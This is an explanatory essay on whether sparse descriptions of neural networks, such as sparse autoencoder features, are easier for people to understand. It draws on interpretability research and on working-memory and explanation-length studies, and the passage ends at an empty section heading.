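# Do Fewer Active Features Make a Neural Network Easier for People to Understand?

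## What is counted and how understanding is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. A network such as a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers to produce an output. The raw numbers mean little to people, so researchers rewrite them as combinations of parts that each have a meaning. They call such a description sparse if it uses only a few of the many available parts at a time.

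Many researchers treat the sparsity of a description as a sign that people will understand it, partly for convenience. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) explains that ratings of how understandable something is are often expensive to collect, and a training procedure cannot optimise for them directly, so researchers often use the number of active parts as a proxy. Whether the proxy works depends on what exactly they count and on what a person must be able to do to show that they understand.

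### Neurons, features and superposition

A single neuron, which is one number in the list, can sometimes be understood on its own. Some vision networks, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves and to little else. This mostly fails in language models, because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who sees that this neuron is active learns very little about what the model is doing.

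A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a direction in the network's activations, a fixed pattern across many neurons that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. A 500-dimensional space can hold only 500 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more at nearly right angles.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in tiny networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. They varied how often each feature was present. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.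 Storing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.3 on each of its neighbours. If features rarely occur together, a network can tolerate this interference or filter it out.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) orders four quantities, each far smaller than the next: the numbers of active features, neurons, features, and possible patterns of active features. For large language models, this ordering is still a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

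### How a sparse autoencoder limits the active count

If a model's features are in superposition, the standard tool for extracting them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons, focusing on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used up to 16 million features for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

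An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then adds up the active features, each in proportion to its strength, to get an approximation of the original activations:

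x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between the original activations and the approximation. The L1 penalty, ‖z‖₁, is the sum of all the feature strengths, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Researchers want to keep a different quantity low, L0, which is the number of features with a non-zero strength. Averaged over many tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), L0 gives the active count. It makes a poor training target because it changes only in jumps. Lowering a strength from 2.0 to 1.9 leaves the count unchanged, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow. The L1 penalty has a slope at every positive strength, and it pushes small strengths to exactly zero. If we consider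 a single feature whose direction has length one, and the activations have strength a along that direction, then the loss at feature strength z is (a − z)² + λz. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if that number would be negative. With λ = 1, a strength of 0.4 becomes 0, and the feature drops out of the count. But a strength of 3 also shrinks, to 2.5, even though that feature should be active. This shrinkage is a known defect of L1 training. An SAE could also reduce the penalty without making anything sparser, by making every strength tiny and every decoder column correspondingly long, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one.

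Gao and colleagues avoided the L1 penalty with a rule named TopK. The encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and training minimizes only reconstruction error. If the strengths are 3, 2, 0.4 and 0.1 and k is 2, the result is 3, 2, 0 and 0, with no shrinkage of the two that remain. The researcher chooses the active count directly instead of adjusting λ and checking what count results.

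A fixed k gives every token the same number of active features, however complex it is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a looser version that fixes the total for a batch of inputs instead. The resulting SAE used a single feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others. A reported L0 is an average, so even when it is low, many features may be active on the one input that matters to an overseer, the person who must judge whether the system is working as intended.

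### Four different counts

The active count is the average number of features active on a token. A feature's firing rate is the share of all inputs on which it is active. Bricken and colleagues call this feature density and found it an extremely useful guide in training. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens, so a feature that fired on all of those tokens and no others would have a firing rate of 0.13%.

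The active count is the sum of the firing rates of every feature in the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention an open-source SAE for the language model GPT-2 with an active count of 65 and a dictionary of 25,000 features, so its average firing rate is 0.26%. But the active count doesn't show how firing is distributed among the features. Sixty-five features that are always on would give the same count as thousands of specialised features that each fire once in several hundred tokens, though interpreting the two sets would be very different tasks.

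How much a person reads depends on how many items the explanation contains, which neither number measures. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied the size of written rule sets, counting the lines in each set and the terms in each line's conclusion. An explanation of an SAE might list every active feature or only the strongest five, and L0 does not determine which.

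The last quantity is the size of a circuit, which is the part of a network that carries out one behaviour, drawn as nodes and edges. A node may be a feature, a neuron or a whole layer component, so a circuit of ten nodes in one study can involve far more computation than a circuit of a hundred in another. Researchers can also reduce the number of nodes without changing the network. *ADAG* (2026), a method for describing circuits automatically, groups features into supernodes, each shown as one node.

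These counts can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model reads 100 tokens, of which 40 are in French text and 40 are in questions, including 20 that are in both. One SAE has two features, "French" and "question", while another has three, "French statement", "question in another language" and "French question". If the direction for "French question" is the sum of the directions for "French" and "question", both SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well. The second has more features but averages fewer active features per token, 0.6 compared with 0.8.

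| What is counted | SAE with two features | SAE with three features |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per token | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Firing rate of each feature | 40% | 20% |
| Lines in an explanation with one line per feature | 2 | 3 |
| Circuit for both behaviours | 2 feature nodes, 2 edges | 3 feature nodes, 4 edges |

By the usual standard, the SAE with three features is better because it is sparser. But a person who wants to know how the model handles French must keep track of two features instead of one. Ayonrinde and colleagues generalize the example. When two features sometimes occur together, giving the combination its own feature always lowers the average number of active features per input by the share of inputs on which both occur (here 20%, or 0.2 features).

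Replacing the two-feature SAE with the three-feature SAE complicates the account of the model's general behaviour, but it can simplify the account of a single prompt. An attribution graph is a circuit diagram for one prompt, showing which features influenced which others and the output. For a French question, the graph from the two-feature SAE has two active features, and the graph from the three-feature SAE has one.

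### Why a low count might help a reader

The idea that fewer active features make a network easier to understand rests on three assumptions, any of which can be false while the others are true. The first is that when fewer features are active, each one comes closer to standing for one thing. The second is that the reader then has less to keep in mind. The third is that having less to keep in mind helps the reader predict the model's behavior and notice more of its errors.

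There is a good but limited geometric argument that sparsity makes features cleaner. If two features never occur together, all the activations lie along two lines. An SAE that uses those lines as its axes needs one non-zero number for each activation. If its axes are turned by 45 degrees, it can describe the data just as exactly, but it needs two. Without a sparsity penalty, nothing favours the meaningful axes over the turned ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, gives this as the intuitive reason why sparse penalties find candidate features. It also says that interpretability is best at an intermediate level of sparsity, because too much sparsity discards information.

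Neurons can remain hard to understand even when only one is active at a time. Before they settled on SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried to build language models that would be readable from the start, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A neuron that responds to several features can give the model a lower loss than one that responds to a single feature. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and sees four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2,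 or about 0.69.

SAEs are trained on reconstruction error, so this calculation does not apply to them, but they have a related problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial data with known features and found that an SAE whose active count is too low mixes features that tend to occur together. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an active count.

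Even if the features are clean, the number active is a good measure of how much a reader must hold in mind only if each feature can be understood separately. Elhage and colleagues hope that breaking a network into separately meaningful parts lets people reason about it "without fitting the whole thing in our heads". Ayonrinde and colleagues make this separateness an explicit condition: understanding a set of features together should amount to understanding each one alone. If what a feature does depends on which others are active, ten active features bring 45 pairs to think about, and a low active count understates the load. The load also depends on the reader's background, since an expert may hold several items in mind as a single chunk. *ADAG* starts from the observation that even after researchers have found and verified a circuit, much work remains before a person can make sense of it.

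The step from a lighter load to better predictions is probably the one that most needs testing, even though it seems obvious, because a short explanation may be wrong. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Barez and colleagues complain that the field pays less attention to faithfulness than to how understandable an explanation looks, which rewards persuasive explanations over accurate ones. For example, a list of three features that omits the one that drove the output is easy to remember but will mislead its reader about the next input.

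Giving people more or less to read may not change how well they understand a system, even when the explanations are accurate. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) showed 271 people restaurant recommendations for groups of five. Each recommendation came from a simple rule, such as "pick the restaurant with the highest total rating". Some participants got no explanation, some got a sentence, and some got the sentence with a chart. The extra detail did not change their understanding, but the choice of rule did. This is only indirect evidence about neural networks, because the study used restaurant rules and varied the detail of the explanations rather than the number of features.

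### What a person has to be able to do

Researchers who test understanding directly mostly give people tasks. Lage and colleagues used three. In one of their invented settings, participants saw the rules a system used to recommend food to aliens. One rule might be that the system recommends dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm.

In a simulation task, the person predicts what the system will do on a new input, such as what it will recommend when the alien is calm. In a verification task, the person also sees an answer and decides whether it agrees with the explanation, such as whether milk fits when the alien is calm. A counterfactual question changes one part of the input and asks whether the answer is still right. For example, suppose it is raining and the system recommended milk for a calm alien, who is now grumpy. Milk is still right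 because of the other half of the rule, which is easy to miss. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define a more demanding counterfactual task, in which the person must work out how to change the input to get a desired output.

Error detection can mean checking whether a system followed its rule or whether the rule itself is a good one. Waterschoot and colleagues gave people a recommendation and asked whether it was correct under the system's rule, which is close to verification. An overseer usually has the harder task of judging the rule too, since a system can follow a bad rule perfectly. Good verification scores therefore do not guarantee that people will catch important mistakes, because a person can confirm that an output matches the explanation and still miss that the model is wrong about the world.

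All of these tasks measure accuracy, which means little without a baseline because people can often guess what a language model will say from the question alone. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore uses two phases. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the model's new answer. Then it predicts again with an explanation added. Barez and colleagues likewise define an explanation's usefulness as the probability of a correct prediction with it minus the probability without it. If people are right 70% of the time with a circuit diagram and 68% without, the diagram has added two percentage points. For debugging, Barez and colleagues propose the same subtraction, using the share of errors people fix instead of the share of correct predictions.

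Researchers also measure response time and self-rated ease. Response time is the number of seconds between a question appearing and the person submitting an answer. Self-rated ease is a person's own report, which Lage and colleagues collected on a five-point scale after each answer, before participants learned whether they had been right. Waterschoot and colleagues asked people to rate statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave". These ratings record a feeling of understanding, and researchers who collect nothing else cannot tell whether the feeling is justified. Waterschoot and colleagues also suggest, based on an unplanned analysis, that researchers should look at performance on each task as well as the combined score.

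### Tests with people and tests without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users of an explanation do their actual job with it. For example, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether their diagnoses improve. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task, as with the alien recipes. This costs less and allows for larger groups of participants without special training. In a functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher uses a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of active features, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, without involving any participants.

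Doshi-Velez and Kim accept the claim that a method is better because it is "more sparse" only if human experiments have already shown that sparsity is the right proxy to measure. They also doubt that sparsity is a single scale, and ask how one would compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes. Each prototype is a whole example, so it may contain far more information than a feature.

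Early work on SAEs relied heavily on evidence that did not involve human test subjects. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that their sparse features were more interpretable than the directions found by older methods, but they measured interpretability with an automated score produced using a language model. Bricken and colleagues relied partly on their own inspection of the features. They had also tried to find a single information-based metric to guide their work, but gave up because it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed to them.

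The proxies disagree with one another. When Gao and colleagues increased the number of active features in their SAEs for GPT-2, simple descriptions based on token patterns fitted the features less well, as the case for sparsity predicts. But over much of the range they tested, the features matched known concepts such as sentiment better, and switching off a single feature disturbed fewer of the model's outputs. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active feature per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate entry for each, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

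## Limits of working memory and the role of chunks

If sparse descriptions help readers, one likely reason is that people can think about only a few things at once. Psychologists study this limit as the capacity of working memory, the temporary store that holds information while a person uses it. The best-known estimate of this capacity is "seven, plus or minus two", but that number doesn't translate directly into a target for the number of active features. The limit applies to units that a person has learned to recognise, so it depends on the reader as well as on the explanation. Whether the reader can take those units one at a time also matters a great deal.

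### Items, bits and chunks

The number seven comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which reviews several kinds of experiment whose results fell near seven. In one kind, people have to identify a single stimulus from a known set. When listeners had to identify tones by pitch, they never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but often made mistakes with five or more. Miller measured this limit in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. However many tones there were, listeners conveyed at most about 2.5 bits, equivalent to telling about six pitches apart without error. The average over many such scales, including loudness, saltiness and line length, was about 6.5 categories.

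This limit could matter for a display that shows a feature's strength by brightness alone. People could identify only about five levels of brightness (2.3 bits), so a reader would probably miss finer differences unless two patches were side by side. People do better when stimuli differ in several ways. Listeners conveyed 7.2 bits, enough for about 150 categories, when tones varied in six properties, although adding properties makes people less accurate on each one.

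Miller concluded that memory for lists is limited differently, by the number of items, almost regardless of how much information each one contains. He called these items chunks. A random decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so the seven or so digits that people can repeat back amount to about 23 bits. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, and a binary digit carries one. If memory held a fixed 23 bits, people could repeat back only two or three such words, but 23 binary digits. They actually managed about five words and about nine binary digits.

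A person can therefore remember more by learning to pack more into each chunk. Someone new to Morse code hears every dot and dash separately, then learns to hear letters, and later whole words. Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith tested this idea on 20 people. At first they could repeat back about nine binary digits or seven octal digits (digits from 0 to 7). Three binary digits make one octal digit, so 101000100 becomes 504. A person who recodes perfectly should therefore be able to remember 21 binary digits as seven octal ones. Smith taught groups of five people different ways to recode. After five or ten minutes of study their spans rose, but by less than expected. Miller argued that the recoding has to be almost automatic, because otherwise a person misses part of the next group while still working out the last one. After long practice, Smith himself could repeat back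 about 40 binary digits.

Miller considered it a mistake to treat the limit on identifying stimuli and the limit on remembering lists as one thing, and he suspected that the recurrence of seven in these results was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

### How many chunks people can hold

Repeating back a list is a poor way to count chunks, because people can rehearse the items silently or group them as they arrive. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) gives the example of the letters FBICBSIBMIRS. Someone who notices the four familiar acronyms has four chunks to remember, while someone who doesn't may have twelve. Cowan defines a chunk as a group of items that are strongly associated with each other and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use.

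To get a cleaner count, Cowan collected experiments that made rehearsal and grouping difficult. In one, by George Sperling, people saw an array of letters, such as three rows of four, for about a twentieth of a second and could report about four letters. Steven Luck and Edward Vogel showed people between one and twelve coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then a blank screen, then a second display in which one square might have changed colour. People were nearly perfect with up to three squares, slightly worse with four and much worse with more. Cowan's own group had adults play a rhyming game while ignoring spoken digits, and occasionally asked them to report the digits they had just heard. They recalled about 3.5 digits, however long the list was. Cowan concluded that people hold three to five chunks on average, with individuals ranging from about two to six.

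Luck and Vogel also used bars that differed in size, orientation, colour and whether they had a gap. People remembered all four properties of a bar as easily as one, so several properties of the same object seem to take up only one place in memory. By analogy, ten active features that all describe one character in a story may be easier for a reader to keep in mind than ten that describe different things.

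Psychologists still disagree about what causes the limit. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* lists candidates including a fixed number of slots, the number of relations between items, and interference among overlapping memories. The figure of four is probably a typical result under strict conditions, which rarely hold when someone studies an explanation at their own pace.

### Chunks differ between readers

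How much a chunk holds depends on what the reader already knows. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) let a master, a strong club player and a beginner look at chess positions for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. With middle-game positions from real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first try, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions. The master's advantage therefore came from familiarity with chess positions, not from a generally better memory.

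Chase and Simon identified the chunks by timing the players as they put down the pieces. Players tended to place related pieces, such as pawns defending one another, within two seconds of each other, while pieces placed after a longer pause usually had little connection to the previous one. Over three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three familiar types, including pawn chains and the usual formations around a castled king. Chase and Simon proposed that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve the arrangement from long-term memory. The label "castled king" would therefore not help a beginner who had learned the phrase but not the arrangements it refers to.

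Three players were too few to settle the details, and one result contradicted the simplest version of the theory. The master's chunks were larger, but there were also more of them, about 7.7 per middle-game position, compared with 5.7 for the club player and 5.3 for the beginner. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures or fill in some pieces from general knowledge of how such positions look. Cowan cites later work by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon in which experts had larger chunks but not more of them.

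The random boards suggest that expertise in reading one model's features may not transfer well to another's. A researcher who has studied a model for months may recognise a familiar group of features as one mechanism, while an overseer who is new to the model reads the same labels one by one. If someone trains a new SAE on that model and it divides the activations differently, the researcher may have to relearn many of the chunks.

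### Parts that a reader must consider together

A count of chunks leaves out how they relate to one another. The psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory to explain why some material is hard to learn, and the theory describes these relations as element interactivity. In *Element interactivity*, Matuschak quotes Sweller's criterion that "Elements interact if they must be assimilated simultaneously." Foreign vocabulary has low interactivity, because a learner can memorise one word without knowing the next. Matuschak explains that solving (a + b)/c = d for a has higher interactivity, because the intermediate steps may make sense only as part of the whole sequence. Learning 500 words takes far longer than learning to solve this equation, but the learner never has to think about many words at once.

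Features whose effects add up are like vocabulary in this respect. Suppose five active features change a model's tendency to refuse a request by +3, +1, −2, +0.5 and −1. A reader can check them one at a time and keep a running total, which ends at 1.5. Fifty features would take ten times as long, but no single step would be harder.

Now suppose that three on/off features determine whether a model refuses a question about medicine. The features indicate whether the question involves a dangerous dose, whether it requests fiction, and whether the user is a clinician.

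| Dangerous dose | Fiction | Clinician off | Clinician on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Answers | Answers |
| Off | On | Answers | Answers |
| On | Off | Refuses | Answers |
| On | On | Refuses | Refuses |

The clinician feature changes the outcome in only one of the four rows, so a reader can't say what it does without knowing whether the other two are on or off. Three on/off features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases, four give 16 and five give 32. If the effects of five features add up, those five effects and a starting value describe all 32 cases. If the features interact, each case can have its own outcome, and there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible rules for turning the five features into a yes or a no.

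An SAE's decoder adds its features together, but this only reconstructs the activations. Later layers can still respond to particular combinations of features, so the combined effect on the output may not equal the sum of the features' separate effects.

Counting cases can overstate the difficulty, because a short rule sometimes covers them all. The table above shows only that the model refuses questions about dangerous doses unless a clinician asks outside fiction. Similarly, if each of five features reverses the answer, every feature interacts with all the others, but a reader can still find the answer by going through the features in order and flipping it each time.

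Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, measured how many interacting variables people can handle when they can't easily break the problem into smaller parts. Participants had to complete partial descriptions of bar graphs to match the data shown. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, which reused the task, gives "People prefer fresh cakes to frozen cakes" as a typical starting point. In a two-way interaction, this preference might be stronger for chocolate cakes than for carrot cakes. In a three-way interaction, the difference between chocolate and carrot might depend on whether the cakes have icing. With two values per variable, a four-way interaction needs 16 bars and a five-way interaction needs 32.

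Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction participants did no better than chance. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) adds that the 30 participants were all academics and that their confidence also fell. On the four-way problems, some said things like "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Inexperience probably doesn't explain the drop, because the participants were used to interpreting this type of data, according to *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), a blog post that quotes a summary of the study.

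According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things in a single decision, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. This four may not be the same limit as Cowan's, because Cowan lists Halford among the researchers who think that storing information and processing it have separate limits. Miller's sevens are another reason not to merge limits just because their numbers match.

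### What a screen changes

A person reading an explanation on a screen doesn't have to remember all of it. Cowan excluded experiments in which the display stayed visible during recall, because people can then report what they hold in mind, look again and take in more. So a designer can't infer much from the four-chunk limit about how many features to show. Chase and Simon also had their players copy positions that stayed in view, and the players copied two or three pieces at a time. For middle games, the master and the beginner both averaged 2.0 pieces per glance. When they looked back at the board between pieces, the master took about 2.8 seconds from one piece to the next, compared with 3.5 for the beginner.

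The screen helps less when the reader has to relate the items. Participants in the study by Halford and colleagues had graphs that showed every value, but they still could not interpret a five-way interaction.

Designers can make variables easier to relate by dividing the problem or combining variables. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies Halford's theory to planning tasks, calls these methods segmentation and conceptual chunking. Segmentation means handling smaller parts of a task one at a time. In the medicine example, an interface could keep "fiction" off and show only the four remaining cases. That makes the table easier to read, but a reader who forgets that the feature is fixed will conclude that clinicians always get an answer.

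Conceptual chunking turns several variables into one. For example, speed depends on distance and time, but a dial shows it as a single reading. That is enough to tell someone the current speed, but it does not show how speed would change with distance or time. A supernode in an attribution graph could hide the relations between its features in the same way. People may also need practice before they can use its label as a chunk, as Smith's recoding lessons suggest. The same may be true of the newly defined concepts in some of Lage and colleagues' decision rules.

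An attribution graph is an extreme form of segmentation because it covers a single prompt, on which every feature has a known value. With five on/off features, the graph covers one of 32 possible combinations. Switching one feature at a time covers five more, and the remaining 26 differ from the original in at least two features. An overseer may need to know about those 26 to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, but the graph does not contain them.

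In the University of Queensland account, Halford warns that a worker with too many variables to consider may be unable to proceed or, more seriously, may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. An overseer might, for example, judge a circuit by its two most prominent features and ignore a third that reverses their effect. People may sometimes notice that a problem is too complex for them, since the academics' confidence fell along with their accuracy. But the academics' task was explicitly about interactions, whereas a list of active features does not show whether the features interact.

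### Why seven is not a target for the active count

Miller's results don't support setting k to seven in the TopK rule. People in the list experiments had to repeat back items they had heard once, whereas a reader can look at a feature again. Their spans were also measured in chunks, while k is the number of active features, each of which is a direction in the network. A novice may need several chunks to understand one feature with an obscure label, and an expert may treat five familiar features as one chunk.

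An explanation may also have to cover a whole passage. A 20-token sentence with seven active features per token has 140 feature activations. With 65 active features per token, as in the GPT-2 SAE that Ayonrinde and colleagues mention, it has 1,300. A reader is unlikely to examine all of them in either case, so a lower active count may not by itself reduce the reader's mental load.

The psychological evidence better supports a limit on how many features a reader must relate in a single judgement. The results of Halford and colleagues put this limit at about four, but performance already falls between three and four, so three would be safer. An explanation with fifty features could stay within the limit if their effects are simply added together, while one with five interacting features could exceed it. This limit is harder to apply than a count of active features, because it depends on how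 the features interact and on what the reader has already learned to see as one unit. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* makes a similar point about teaching, where counting the interacting elements in the material is easy but finding out what a learner already knows takes a teacher's judgement or a test.

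## How the length of an explanation affects speed and accuracy

If readers can take the parts of an explanation one at a time, a longer explanation should take them more time but may not cause more mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving people explanations of different lengths and measuring how quickly and accurately they used them. The explanations were written rules, lists of visual concepts and small models that people worked through by hand. None used features from an SAE, so the experiments show how people cope with length in general, but not how many active features are too many.

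### Rules about aliens

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the study about aliens' preferences, is the most detailed. It describes six experiments, three about food and three about medicine, each with 150 recruits from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The food and medicine versions had the same logic but different words, and the medicine version was meant to feel riskier. Because the experiments were about aliens, participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or drugs.

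One of the rule sets that Lage and colleagues give combines the earlier rule about dairy and vegetables with another. In plainer wording, it looks like this:

| If this is true | The alien wants |
|---|---|
| It is calm, or it is nodding and the weather is sunny | Spices, or vegetables with grains |
| The weather is rainy and it is grumpy, or it is calm | Dairy or vegetables |

Suppose the weather is sunny and the alien is nodding and grumpy. The first line applies, because the alien is nodding and it is sunny. The second doesn't, because it isn't raining and the alien isn't calm. The answer to the simulation question is therefore that the alien wants either spices or vegetables with grains. For a verification question about a meal of rice and carrots, the participant would also check an on-screen dictionary, see that rice is a grain and carrots are a vegetable, and answer yes. A counterfactual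 question might change "sunny" to "rainy" and ask whether a recommended spice would still satisfy the alien. The answer is no, because only the second line now applies and the alien wants dairy or vegetables.

Each participant took part in one experiment, which lasted about 19 minutes on average and paid $3. The analysis included only people who answered every question correctly in at least one of two sets of three practice questions. Lage and colleagues also removed six people who spent more than five minutes on a single question. That left 367 of the original 900 participants, with 52 to 70 in each experiment. The results therefore describe people who could already follow rules like these, and the practice questions may have excluded those most likely to get lost in a long explanation.

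### The cost of a line and the cost of a new concept

Two of the six experiments varied length, with rule sets of two, five or ten lines and two or five terms in each line's conclusion. Another two varied the number of new concepts (one, three or five), and the last two varied how often the relevant conditions appeared in the rules.

A new concept is a term that the reader has to learn from the explanation itself. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which reports an earlier round of the research, uses rules about an alien. One line defines "windy" as the alien checking the news or coughing. A participant who reads that it is the weekend and the alien is coughing must first work out that this counts as windy, then find the line about windy weekends. Other versions of the rules don't name the concept, and the line about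 weekends contains "checking the news or coughing" in full.

Lage and colleagues estimated how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly:

| Change to the explanation | Food rules | Medicine rules |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
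| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | −7.9 seconds | −13.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | +0.9 seconds | +1.9 seconds |

Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine. The number of new concepts and whether they were named had statistically significant effects in both versions, but repetition had no significant effect in either. The paper's text describes the effects of lines and terms as significant only for food, but its p-values are significant only for the other version, so the text has probably swapped the two.

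The times added by an extra line and a new concept are not quite comparable, because Lage and colleagues wrote the questions so that participants needed every new concept to reach the answer. An extra line could be irrelevant, and the conditions were in colour, so people could scan for the ones that mattered. This may partly explain why a new concept added six seconds and an extra line added one. If the same is true of features, a long list of irrelevant ones may burden a reader less than a few that the reader has to work through, provided the irrelevant ones are easy to spot.

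The time each extra line took also varied between experiments. In the earlier round, which tested only verification, Narayanan and colleagues estimated it at 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as long as in the later experiments.

Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to help, because a name replaces a long clause. They suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer to find the answer in one long line rather than two short ones. Another possible reason is that participants had no time to learn the concepts, since each one appeared only twice in the rules and every question was about a different alien. Smith's participants also gained less than expected from a few minutes of recoding lessons.

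In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) found that grouping details in an explanation made people more accurate, while removing details made them faster. Participants saw two examples from a category, such as slow-growing cacti, each with an explanation of why it belonged. They then classified six new specimens without explanations. Some people got full explanations for the examples. For others, the researchers removed details that made no difference among the specimens in the study, grouped details that led to the same result, or did both. In a simplified example, a flower needs water if it grows in water or in mud, so the grouped explanation gives its habitat as "water or mud".

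Naming concepts slowed people down when the rules stayed on the screen, whereas grouping helped when they had to remember the rule and apply it to new cases. That would make sense if grouping mainly helps memory. But the grouped explanations also contained more information. Someone who reads that a flower needs water because it grows in "water or mud" learns that mud counts too, which they wouldn't learn from "water" alone. This extra information could explain the gain in accuracy, in which case the gain isn't evidence that fewer items are easier to understand.

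Removing details from an explanation can lead people to make errors that the experiment could not detect. In the flower example, a flower needs spiky leaves to have a scent, but the explanation can leave out the leaves because they are spiky on every flower in the set. A person who learned the shorter rule could wrongly predict that a smooth-leaved flower has a scent.

### Why accuracy changed so little

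In the alien experiments, none of the changes to the explanations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but this doesn't show that length makes no difference. Lage and colleagues corrected for running 66 tests, so a result needed a p-value below about 0.0008 to count as significant. With the medicine rules, longer conclusions were associated with lower accuracy (p = 0.011). Based on the estimated effect, someone who was right 90% of the time with two terms in each conclusion would be right about 86% of the time with five. The difference may be due to chance, but a drop of that size would matter to an overseer.

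The type of question mattered much more than the length of the explanation. In the length experiments, the estimates imply that a person who answered 90% of simulation questions correctly would get only about 69% of counterfactual questions right with the medicine rules, and 62% with the food rules. People also took 14 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions. They rated these questions about one point harder on the five-point scale, while an extra line raised the difficulty rating by 0.05 points.

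Lage and colleagues think accuracy was so stable partly because they told participants to be accurate first and fast second, so people who found a question hard could spend longer on it. In the pilot studies, time pressure led to much lower accuracy because participants would guess when time was running out. An overseer who has an hour to review a hundred explanations is under time pressure, like the pilot participants, so longer explanations could well lead to more mistakes.

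In the earlier round, accuracy with the medicine rules fell slightly as the number of lines grew, but rose with the number of new concepts. Both effects were significant. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity force people to think more slowly and carefully. They did not test this explanation, and the rise did not appear in the later experiments.

### Lists of visual concepts

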